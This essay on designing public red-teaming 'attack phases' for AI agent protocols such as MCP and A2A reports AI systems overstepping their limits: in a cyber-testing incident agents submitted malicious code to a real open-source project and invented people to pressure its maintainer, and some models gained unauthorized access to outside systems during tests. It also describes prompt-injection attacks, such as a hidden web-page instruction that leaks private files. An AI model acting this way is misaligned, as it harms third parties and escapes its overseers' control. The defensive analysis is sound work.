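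Closed testing also has weaknesses that secrecy makes harder to correct. Kennedy and colleagues summarize the main criticisms of in-house red-teaming: testers may know too much about the system to approach it as an outsider would, they may look for the harms the developer has already defined, and they may have backgrounds that are too similar. Weedon wants developers to explain which findings they acted on and why, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a real test from "accountability theater".

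Kennedy and colleagues propose public red-teaming in partnership with governments, and describe three exercises from late 2024. In one, a pilot with NIST, 457 US residents tried to make three language models fail at everyday jobs, such as giving safe advice about meals or discussing films without spoilers. Any adult in the country could enter. In another, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Singapore's government is using the results to develop new tests. These exercises show how a varied group can find problems that a company's staff might not think of. They are less informative about determined thieves, and a random member of the public is unlikely to find a subtle flaw in an authorization protocol.

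The remaining exercise suggests a way to combine open entry with restricted access. Its organizers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST pilot and had them attack office software at a security conference. Four companies had submitted the software for testing. The maintainers of an agent protocol could similarly hold a public round on the specification and a test application, then arrange supervised access to proprietary clients for the top performers. Companies would still control access to their products but would no longer choose the attackers.

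## Defining the target and what counts as a break

The organizers of an attack phase have to decide beforehand what people may attack and which results would refute the designers' claims. NIST's AES-128 threshold largely settled this for ciphers, but agent infrastructure has no such number, and its parts fail in different ways. One counterexample is enough to show that a protocol rule fails. For code, developers can test or prove that a property holds for certain inputs. If a model obeys a malicious instruction once in ten thousand attempts, that result refutes a claim only if the developer promised a maximum failure rate.

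### Claims about a protocol

Maintainers can make an absolute claim about a protocol, such as "no compliant client can read another client's context without permission", but to make it refutable they must also describe the attacker and the evidence they will accept. Lotfi and colleagues provide most of a template in their analysis of A2A. Their attacker knows the whole specification, cannot break encryption and sends only messages that the protocol permits, but may act as a client, an agent that receives tasks or an intermediary. A flaw has three parts: a sequence of steps that compliant parties could take, a security property that the sequence violates, and the missing rule that would have prevented it. A submission with all three gives maintainers a result they can check and a starting point for the repair.

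Under one definition, a flaw counts only if the specification states the violated property as a security goal. This protects maintainers from complaints about properties they never promised, but it also rewards vagueness, since a specification without stated goals could have no flaws. Besides violations of a MUST, Zheng and colleagues record a "recommendation gap" where the specification has only a SHOULD and a "design gap" where it doesn't mention the matter. In MCP, servers MUST reject unauthorized requests, but obtaining the user's consent is only a SHOULD. If only violations of a MUST counted, an attacker who got an agent to act without consent would not have violated MCP. The maintainers should therefore publish their security claims as a separate list and judge attacks against that list, whether the specification uses MUST or SHOULD.

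The word "read" also needs a definition. In the A2A flaw, the agent may use the first customer's history to answer the second customer's questions without giving the second customer a copy. A claim about access to stored messages might remain true even if that attack succeeds. A better claim is that nothing from one client's context reaches another client in any form. Testers could plant a random code word in the first conversation and try to get the agent to repeat it in the second.

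Attackers will also find rules with two possible meanings. Zheng and colleagues' tool explores both meanings and records the ambiguity as a separate kind of failure. An attack phase should accept such findings, because developers will choose different meanings and their software will then connect with each other's.

### Claims about code

Developers often test code by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can show that a program crashes, but it can't show that it never will. A formal proof can, because it covers every input within its stated limits, and a computer can check each step. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work.

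Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026), a response to the project, explains the method:

1. The system takes a library and its existing fuzz harness, a small program that passes test inputs to the library.
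2. It compiles the two into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof that the program meets its specification.
4. Rocq, a proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of Claude's proofs establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. The work covered 239 entry points and exposed hundreds of bugs. Only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger some of them, so fuzzing would probably have missed those.

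For a property such as "no incoming message can corrupt an SDK's memory", a proof is better than an attack phase, because attackers try only some inputs and a proof covers all of them up to a set limit. The SDK's maintainers could prove the property, then ask attackers to spend their time elsewhere.

But a fuzz harness uses a library in only one way, so a developer who calls the same functions in a different, equally legal order gets no guarantee. *Pre-QED* shows that a proof can hold while the library still has bugs. It also presents broader harnesses for 29 libraries, meant to cover every legal use and released as open challenges. Another limit is that the modelled machine is not x86, which most servers and PCs use. This gap is already narrowing, as *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process running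 an x86 program.

A wrong specification is harder to fix with more computing power. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false step into formal mathematics, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but readers can check the example.

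A proof about a program also leaves out the software it runs on. *who watches the watchers*, a personal blog post, reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language that version was written in. An attack phase can therefore complement a proof. The developers would publish the theorem alongside a claim in plain English, and anyone who got the real program to violate that claim would have found a break, even if the theorem was true.

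### Claims about model behaviour

Nobody has a mathematical definition of obeying only the user, so a claim about a model has to be based on measurement. It needs a success rate, a limit on the resources attackers may use, and a threshold for how much harm counts as a break.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

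| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a developer advertises an attack success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 attempts will probably still beat the agent, so the number of attempts matters as much as the rate.

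Testers have to estimate p. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that outcome would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 failures, for example, testers can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, which still allows up to a 63% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 1%, they would need a bound of about 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 failures in a row. One success among the n attempts raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

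Large competitions fall short of this. The one that CAISI helped analyse averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. Even if all of them had failed, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would have been about 0.016%, which allows up to a 14% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts.

These calculations also understate the agent's vulnerability, because real attempts are not independent. An attacker may try a thousand variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad, they all fail. Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each, and an undiscovered trick would work half the time. If each person has a 1% chance of thinking of it, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. The organizers would then record 10,000 failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate. Once someone publishes the trick, anyone who uses it will succeed 50% of the time.

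*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that test results support statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set as the test tasks. A new method of attack is outside that set, so the results don't support such predictions about it.

Counting people instead of attempts would be less misleading. If none of 100 participants found a working method, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that another person with similar skills and time would find one. Even this bound is too low if the participants read the same papers and shared ideas. It also covers only one newcomer, and a thousand criminals would have many more chances to find a method.

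The organizers should also count an attack as a break only if it works repeatedly. They could freeze each submitted attack, run it 100 times on fresh copies of the agent and accept it if it succeeds at least five times. An attack that works 10% of the time would pass this test about 98% of the time, while one that works 1% of the time would pass less than 1% of the time. However, an attack with a 1% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can send the victim 100 emails. For attacks that steal passwords or payments, the organizers should therefore run more trials and set a much lower threshold than for attacks that only make the agent give a misleading answer.

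If nobody succeeds, an accurate announcement would include the number of attackers, the hours they spent and the threshold they failed to reach, without any prediction about what the next attacker will find.

### A sample claim for a file server

Consider a tool server that lets an agent read and edit files in one folder that the user has shared. Its maintainers could publish this claim:

| Part | Wording |
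|---|---|
| Promise | The server never reveals or changes a file outside the shared folder |
| Target | Version 1.0 of the server, including its SDK and every library it loads |
| Attacker's powers | Knows the source code, can put any file or link in the shared folder, and can send any sequence of tool calls, but has no other access to the machine |
| Assets | All files outside the folder, including 20 that each contain a secret random string |
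| Allowed configurations | Windows, macOS and Linux, with the default settings or any combination of documented options |
| Success test | The attacker submits a script, the organizers run it on ten fresh copies, and it wins if any run outputs a secret string or changes an outside file |
| Exclusions | Flaws in the operating system, users who share the whole disk, attacks that only slow or stop the server, and theft of or damage to files inside the folder |

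Zheng and colleagues mention MCP servers that let attackers read arbitrary files, so the promise addresses a mistake that developers do make. The attacker's powers include links because a link inside the folder can point to a file outside it. One success in ten is enough because some bugs depend on timing. An attacker might replace an ordinary file with a link after the server has checked it and just before the server opens it.

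The most important choice is to let the attacker send any tool call. This assumes that the attacker already has full control of the model through prompt injection, so the security claim can be absolute, with no need to estimate how often prompt injection succeeds.

The last exclusion leaves out the theft of invoices from the shared folder through a malicious web page. The file server cannot prevent this, because the user has given the agent permission to read those files. The client's maintainers would need a second claim to cover it. For a client with a named model and a web server connected, they might claim that 200 attackers, each given four weeks and 10,000 attempts, will not find a web page that gets a shared file sent to an outsider in five or more of 100 runs.

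### When passing means little

A few changes that look reasonable would make the file server's security claim nearly worthless. The maintainers could limit the claim to Linux because most of them use Linux, forbid links because few users need them, and exclude the SDK because another team maintains it. They could also allow only tool calls generated by one model. The server might then withstand a month of attacks and still expose the whole disk of a Windows user whose project folder contains a link. Balancer's auditors excluded the mathematics library in a similar way.

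Conditions can weaken a claim as much as exclusions. If a claim applied only to servers that met MCP's unworkable rule about sanitizing tool outputs, it would be true only because no real server meets that condition, as with the theorem about 3^x = 5.

Before the attack phase begins, the organizers could apply their draft rules to flaws researchers have already found in similar servers. If the rules would have excluded many of them, the scope is too narrow. The organizers could also publish the draft for comment, as NIST does, so that prospective attackers can object to any exclusion.

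### The test range

Attackers need a test range, which is a closed environment where they can attack copies of the target without harming anyone else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found out what can happen when a range is not closed.

UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated networks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to the company's model Mythos 5. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting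 harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had to break out. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The activity had begun on 25 July, but the institute had only general security monitoring and no system for watching the test as it ran. The team stopped the runs within about an hour of learning of the activity.

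One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. This put outsiders at risk and meant the runs were no longer independent, so a success rate calculated from them would have been misleading.

A range that is meant to be closed may still be connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the evaluation partner had misconfigured the environment. A program inside each copy of the range could regularly try to reach an outside address and stop the run if it succeeded.

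UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

An attack phase on agent infrastructure needs similar precautions, because attackers will bring AI agents of their own. An agent told to break a file server at any cost might decide that its maintainer's real email account is the easiest way in. The organizers could provide:

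- a separate copy of the target for each attacker, which they reset after every run
- invented files and emails, with random strings that are easy to recognize if they leak
- a mail server that accepts messages but never delivers them, and local copies of the tools and web pages that attackers need
- a full record of every message, tool call and model output
- a fixed model version and fixed settings

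Records are useful long after a test. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents, from January 2026, months later in stored transcripts that its first search had missed. Keeping the tested model unchanged is harder, because the company that hosts it may change or retire it. Organizers can keep an exact copy of a model with downloadable weights, but it may be easier to fool than the models most users have. Even an unchanged model can answer differently each time, which is another reason to repeat each attack.

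Organizers cannot assume that a model will behave well just because it knows that people could get hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. Likewise, an agent developer should not dismiss a successful attack just because the model may have recognized a fake mailbox.

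### Designs that hold when the model is fooled

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Agent developers can apply the same principle to their products, which would let them make firmer claims.

In Snyk's example, where a hidden instruction on a web page gets an agent to leak a private file, ordinary code in the client could provide the missing protection. Once the model has read a web page, the client would block sending anything from a private file unless the user approved that file and that recipient. The model might still write the tool calls the hidden instruction asked for, but the client would not carry out the last one, which sends the file.

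The maintainers could then claim that no web page can cause the client to send out a private file without approval. One recorded counterexample would refute this. Attackers could also replace the model with a script that makes the worst possible tool calls. This takes less compute than running a model thousands of times and does not depend on which model the user has.

Attackers would still have many details to probe. In Snyk's example, the file left through the server that fetches web pages, because a page request can carry data to the site's owner. A client that monitored only email would miss it. An agent might also copy a file's contents into its notes and send the notes an hour later, so the client would have to track where text came from.

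Even if the client worked perfectly, a malicious page could still make the agent's summary false. The rule would also interrupt legitimate work, such as looking up a supplier online and then emailing it an order form. Users who see many approval requests may start accepting them without reading, and the claim would remain true even if their files then went to strangers. Organizers could measure how often volunteers approve a malicious request, but the result would again be a rate, which could rise as people got used to the prompts.

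## Who attacks, what they are paid and what protects them

A precise claim and a secure test range are useless unless skilled attackers take part. Rivalry and academic credit attract cryptographers, but they are weaker motives for attacking a draft of MCP or A2A, so the draft's maintainers would depend more on people who want prize money or a reputation as bounty hunters. Criminals can wait until people install the software, because they have no one to steal from before then.

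Microsoft had this problem with its browser, Internet Explorer. Many researchers sold flaws to brokers, who used them to protect their own customers. According to Microsoft (2013), many brokers didn't pay for flaws in beta software, so some researchers kept what they found until the final release. Microsoft therefore offered its own 30-day bounty for flaws in the beta of Internet Explorer 11. Katie Moussouris, a Microsoft security strategist, explained in *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013) that the aim was to pay when there were few other buyers, not to outbid the black market.

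Several reports qualified for payment in those 30 days. The first 30 days of the previous version's beta had produced none serious enough for a security bulletin, according to Microsoft's *Bounty News Update* (2013). OnMSFT's *Microsoft awards first $100k bounty for mitigation bypass technique* reports that Microsoft paid six researchers $28,000 for fifteen bugs. The result suggests that a modest payment can lead researchers to report bugs earlier, although the newer browser may just have had more flaws.

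*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, found that researchers benefit in the long term from switching to newly launched programmes. A new attack phase for each major release could attract researchers for the same reason.

### A worked example

Suppose the maintainers of the file server from the previous section hold a four-week attack phase. The figures below are assumptions, not estimates:

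- The server has one serious flaw, and everyone who reports it gets an equal share of a $50,000 prize.
- A skilled attacker has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in 80 hours and could earn $150 an hour elsewhere.
- Each rival independently has a 5% chance of finding the flaw and reports it if they do.
- If nobody reports the flaw, the attacker can sell or exploit it after launch.

With n rivals, an attacker who reports the flaw gets an average share of the reward equal to (1 − 0.95^(n+1)) / (0.05 × (n + 1)). An attacker who withholds it until after launch gets nothing if any rival finds it. Withholding therefore pays better only if the flaw's value after launch, multiplied by the chance that no rival finds it, exceeds the average payment for reporting.

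| Rivals | Average payment for reporting | Expected pay per hour of searching | Chance that no rival finds the flaw | Value above which holding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $125 | 100% | $50,000 |
| 20 | $31,400 | $79 | 36% | $88,000 |
| 100 | $9,800 | $25 | 0.6% | $1.7 million |

Having many attackers makes it much riskier to keep a flaw secret, but also less worthwhile to look for one. An attacker with 20 rivals would need a prize of about $96,000 to match pay of $150 an hour. Some people would take part for less, because they enjoy the work or their employer depends on the server.

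*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a similar race in which only the first finder gets paid. In the model, a vendor running a private bounty should invite fewer ethical hackers than the number of criminals it expects. This supports limiting entry, but the vendor in the model is maximizing profit, and the maintainers of a public protocol may care more about finding every flaw.

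The example also assumes that there is a flaw to find. If the server is sound, nobody gets paid, and people who expect that may stay away. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes planting artificial bugs in bounty systems to make them more effective. In an attack phase, planted bugs would guarantee that somebody could win. They would also help organizers interpret a lack of reports, because attackers who miss the planted bugs have probably missed real ones too. The organizers would have to remove every planted bug before release.

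### Early bonuses and later bounties

A bonus for early reports makes it less attractive to hold a flaw until after launch. If the average payment doubled in the first week, an attacker with 20 rivals would hold the flaw only if it were worth more than about $175,000 after launch. The Fusaka contest gave double points in the first week and 1.5 times the points in the second (Ethereum Foundation, *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!*, 2025).

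More than 510 people took part over four weeks, according to Sherlock, which hosted the contest. They found four high-severity, two medium-severity and eight low-severity flaws in code that had already been through extensive internal review. The high-severity findings raised the prize pool to $500,000. Developers fixed the problems and reviewers checked the fixes before the upgrade went live on 3 December 2025. Ethereum is a protocol with several independent implementations, so the contest is good evidence that a paid attack phase can work for something more complicated than a cipher.

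The Ethereum Foundation's rules for another upgrade, Glamsterdam, can reward waiting. Its *Program Bug Bounty* page sets half the usual reward for flaws reported before the upgrade reaches a first test network. The reward rises to twice the usual amount a day after the upgrade reaches that network, then falls to 1.5 times at a second test network. Because the multiplier depends on the date of the report, someone who finds a flaw in the first period can earn four times as much by waiting, which pays if there is more than a 25% chance that the flaw will still qualify. The foundation may want to avoid paying for bugs that developers would soon find themselves, but a researcher who waits delays the repair.

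A bounty after launch can cause the same problem. In the worked example with no rivals, a law-abiding researcher would gain by waiting if the maintainers' bounty after launch paid more than $50,000 for the same flaw. The maintainers should therefore pay at least as much during the attack phase as afterwards. They also need rules for insiders, who could withhold flaws they find, or plant new ones, and claim the reward later. Ethereum's bounty gives foundation staff and members of the covered software teams points but no money, and this restriction lasts until 90 days after they leave.

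Gal-Or and colleagues find that a vendor with a bounty programme should release its product earlier, because the bounty reduces the value of further delay. They warn that this holds only within their model, and that a bounty complements good testing before release but does not replace it. Maintainers under pressure to launch could easily ignore the need for that testing.

No affordable prize would have matched the $128 million that attackers took from Balancer. An attack phase helps against such thieves mainly by getting someone else to find the flaw first. When the target is a new version of a protocol already in use, a flaw in the draft may also exist in the current version, where a thief can exploit it immediately. Organizers would need an urgent reporting procedure for such flaws, like the one Code4rena has for live contracts.

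### AI systems as attackers

AI agents make attacking much cheaper. If an entrant in the worked example could replace the 80 hours with $1,000 of computing and keep the 20% chance, entering would be profitable even against 100 rivals.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested this on smart contracts, where the value of an attack is easy to measure. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's source code, a simulated blockchain and 60 minutes, and succeeds if its attack script makes a profit. Ten models together exploited 207 of them. Some models might have read about those thefts in training, so the team also tested them on contracts exploited after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such contracts.

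The team also ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. It found two flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. The average profit was $109 per exploit, so such a search was barely worthwhile for a thief in October 2025. But a real attacker exploited one of the flaws four days after an agent found it.

Newer models are much better at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every vulnerability in the test, taking $35 million in simulated funds. On ExploitGym, which has 898 known flaws in widely used software, it built working attacks for 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the agents in ExploitGym started with a description of the flaw, and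 the software's extra defences were off.

Finding every flaw is harder than exploiting one. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 smart-contract vulnerabilities from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% when its task was to drain a contract's funds. Agents did worse when they had to list the vulnerabilities, and sometimes stopped after finding one. Maintainers need an attack phase to report every serious flaw, because a thief can exploit any that remain.

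Different models also report different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects. Removing duplicates and false alarms reduced 446 findings to 121 potential issues. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by a single model. This suggests that organizers should use several models and that even three will miss a lot. But some of the 121 may still be false alarms, which would also reduce the overlap. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by another vendor, Contrast Security, which found that AI security tools agreed on just 5% of findings.

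Auditors also use agents to build better tools. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system for running programs and proving that they ran correctly. Over six months, the firm's agents built tools including a decompiler, which turns compiled code back into readable code, and a formal model of the system. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs. Agents could do similar work on a protocol before an attack phase begins, so that human attackers start with good tools.

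### What a compute budget could replace

The cost of running a model is a poor guide to the total cost, because somebody has to check the results. Contrast Security estimates that scanning two million lines of code costs about $315, while sorting through the findings costs $128,000 (Smith 2026, *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*). The company sells security tools, which is some reason to doubt the exact ratio, but Anthropic had a similar experience. Besides the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview found a faster attack on a version of AES weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. The discovery took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

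| AI search | Computing cost | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on 2,849 smart contracts | $3,476 | Automatic, because the attack script either makes a profit or doesn't |
| A2ABreak on the A2A specification | $40.97 for a full run | About 15 minutes or less of human review per candidate flaw |
| Mythos Preview on HAWK | About $100,000 | Fairly easy, because the attack runs on a small version |
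| Mythos Preview on 7-round AES | About $100,000 | Two people for nearly a month |
| Scan of two million lines of code | About $315 | $128,000 |

With $100,000, organizers could run A2ABreak about 2,400 times, or pay for one search like the one that broke HAWK. A sensible use would be to have several models search the specification, the SDKs and the sample servers before human contestants start, so that prize money isn't spent on easy bugs. The organizers could then repeat the search after every repair, since repairs caused new flaws at Cetus and GMX and few human contestants would reread the same code ten times.

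Computing power is less able to replace people who question the designers' assumptions. A model searching for violations of a written claim may never check whether the claim leaves out something users care about. People also have to keep the models working on hard problems. Claude's early responses ruled out any improvement to the attacks on AES, and an Anthropic researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new.

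Money alone also can't buy access to the strongest attackers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography results from an internal Claude model, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. One presented a new attack, and three supported the security of some lattice systems. Outsiders learned what the model could do when Anthropic chose to tell them. Anthropic also created MCP and uses it in its products. If Anthropic used an internal model to look for flaws in a new version of MCP and reported nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had found none, made little effort or kept a finding private.

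Organizers could reduce this problem by asking several competing AI companies to run their best internal models on the same frozen version. Each company would agree beforehand to disclose how much computing it used and to give every finding to an independent judge. No company would want a rival to find an embarrassing flaw that its own model had missed, and this incentive might partly replace the rivalry between AES designers. Echo's results suggest that the different models would complement one another. But all the companies might prefer an early release, and outsiders could not easily check that they had used their best models.

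Independent attackers can get some help from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the companies decide who qualifies. OpenAI has committed $10 million in API credits for defensive security work, especially on open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for people who use Claude to secure their own software and infrastructure.

### Handling the reports

The data-transfer tool curl, which has perhaps thirty billion installations, shows what can happen when attacking takes little effort. Stenberg's *The pressure* and earlier posts report that from 2019 curl's bounty programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, which was excellent value. More than 15% of reports were genuine in the earlier years, but fewer than 5% were in 2025, as people submitted plausible nonsense written by AI. The average number of reports the team had to read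 to find a real flaw therefore rose from under seven to over twenty.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. According to LWN, people admitted this in three or four reports and then stopped. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026, and the number of reports dropped substantially.

Then, from about March, curl began to receive many good reports, even though it no longer paid for them. Soon more than one arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025. Midway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. None of the vulnerabilities found in the last few years was worse than medium severity, but the team still had to check and fix each one. Stenberg wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours. Ending payment had removed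 a reason to send nonsense, but it could not prevent overload once AI tools became good at finding real flaws.

Other programmes had similar trouble:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which used donations to reward flaws in open-source software, paused payments. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*).
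- Node.js, a volunteer-run project that depended on that money, stopped paying for reports.
- Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, saw submissions more than quadruple in three weeks of March, mostly false alarms or poor AI-generated reports. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April (Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*).

An attack phase would concentrate this work into a few weeks. If 500 people sent three reports each and each report took an hour to check, judging them would take about nine people working full time for four weeks. Volunteer maintainers could not do that while preparing a release, so the budget has to cover judges as well as prizes. In the Fusaka contest, 85 of the 99 findings were informational.

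The file server's success test would remove most of this burden, because a machine can run each submitted script and nobody has to read long reports about attacks that don't work. Specification flaws still need human judges, but the organizers could require reports to include the three parts that Lotfi and colleagues used: the steps, the violated property and the missing rule. The organizers could also limit how many undecided reports each person may have.

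Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a report but rejected the idea, partly because it would deter some people who had found real problems. AI can also help sort reports. The bounty platform HackenProof handles 70% of submissions without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). Organizers who use AI this way should check a random sample of the rejected reports, because one wrongly rejected report could matter more than all the others.

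AI also makes duplicates harder to judge, since entrants who use the same model may submit the same flaw in different words. Equal sharing rewards cheating. If two people find a flaw, each gets half, but if one of them submits it under three names, that person gets three quarters. Organizers therefore need to verify winners' identities, as Ethereum's bounty program does before it pays.

### Legal protection

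Attackers also need to know that nobody will sue them or close their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise by a system's owner to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's standard safe-harbour terms exclude research done for extortion. The hackers who kept $47 million from the Liquid Network as a "reward" would have struggled to claim such protection.

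In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. The policy does not stop companies from suing them or other countries from prosecuting them. It also concerns security research, while much AI testing looks for harmful behaviour that involves no break-in.

AI companies' terms of service create a further risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that some researchers fear losing job opportunities at these companies. The talk proposes that companies voluntarily commit to protecting clearly defined good-faith research, so that people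 outside their selective access programmes could also take part. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which gives companies and researchers shared terms for authorizing tests. It protects researchers only if the system's owner adopts it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity work are narrower. They give approved users extra permissions but do not by themselves protect everyone who tests in good faith.

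The legal risk is small for an open protocol, since anyone can download the specification and attack a copy of the SDK on their own computer. The risk grows when the target includes a proprietary client or a hosted model. MCP's maintainers can authorize attacks on their own test range, but not on a company's live server. Organizers would therefore need written permission from every company whose product is in the range.

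Entrants who use AI also need permission from the model's provider. An agent that tries thousands of ways to steal files looks much like a criminal's agent, so the provider's automatic safeguards may block it or suspend the entrant's account mid-attack. To prevent this, organizers could register entrants with the main providers before the phase starts.

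## How long to attack, who decides and what happens to the findings

Organizers have to set a closing date before they know how hard the flaws will be to find. In his survey of cryptographic competitions, Bernstein describes a simple model of this problem in which p(M) is the probability that someone publicly breaks a design within M months of its publication. Attackers broke 5 of the 15 AES candidates within twelve months, which gives an estimate of about one third for p(12), but Bernstein cautions that this estimate needs much more data.

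### What a quiet period proves

Suppose organizers wait M months and then choose at random among the designs that nobody has broken. By then, attackers have eliminated a share p(M) of the designs. If p(∞) is the share that someone will break eventually, the chance that the chosen design is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M))

The model assumes that designs fail independently and that the public eventually finds every attack a criminal or a spy agency would find. In Bernstein's count of post-quantum submissions, a submission chosen at random from those that survived the first year had at least a 25% chance of failing.

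Some flaws take much longer to find. The hash function MD5 came out in 1992 and was insecure from the start, but nobody publicly refuted its main security claim for twelve years. By 2010, malware called Flame was exploiting the weakness with a variant of the attack that was new to public researchers.

If no one breaks a design in ten weeks, the length of MCP's 2026 window, that is only weak evidence that the design is secure. If attackers broke designs at a steady rate and broke a third of them within a year, they would break about 7.5% in the first ten weeks. More than three quarters of the designs they would break that year would still appear secure. The true share of early breaks is probably higher, because people find the easiest attacks first.

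What silence proves depends on how likely the attackers were to find a flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that a draft contains one serious flaw:

| Chance that attackers would report the flaw if it existed | Chance that it exists, given that nobody reported one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

MCP's 2026 window probably belongs near the top of this table, because the maintainers did not ask for attacks. A shorter phase with paid attackers could belong further down. Bernstein thinks a shortage of experts explains late breaks more simply than a chain of ideas that takes years to work out. If he is right, prize money and AI agents can shorten the wait. Participants in the Fusaka contest found four high-severity flaws in four weeks.

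AI models can't fully replace a long attack phase, because people need time to publish partial results that others can use. Claude Mythos Preview's quick attack on HAWK relied on a paper that researchers had published a year earlier.

### The cost of waiting

MCP changes too quickly for a year-long attack phase on each version, because the next version would replace the one under attack before the phase ended. The last two versions came out eight months apart, the next is due eight months after the latest, and the maintainers plan two releases a year.

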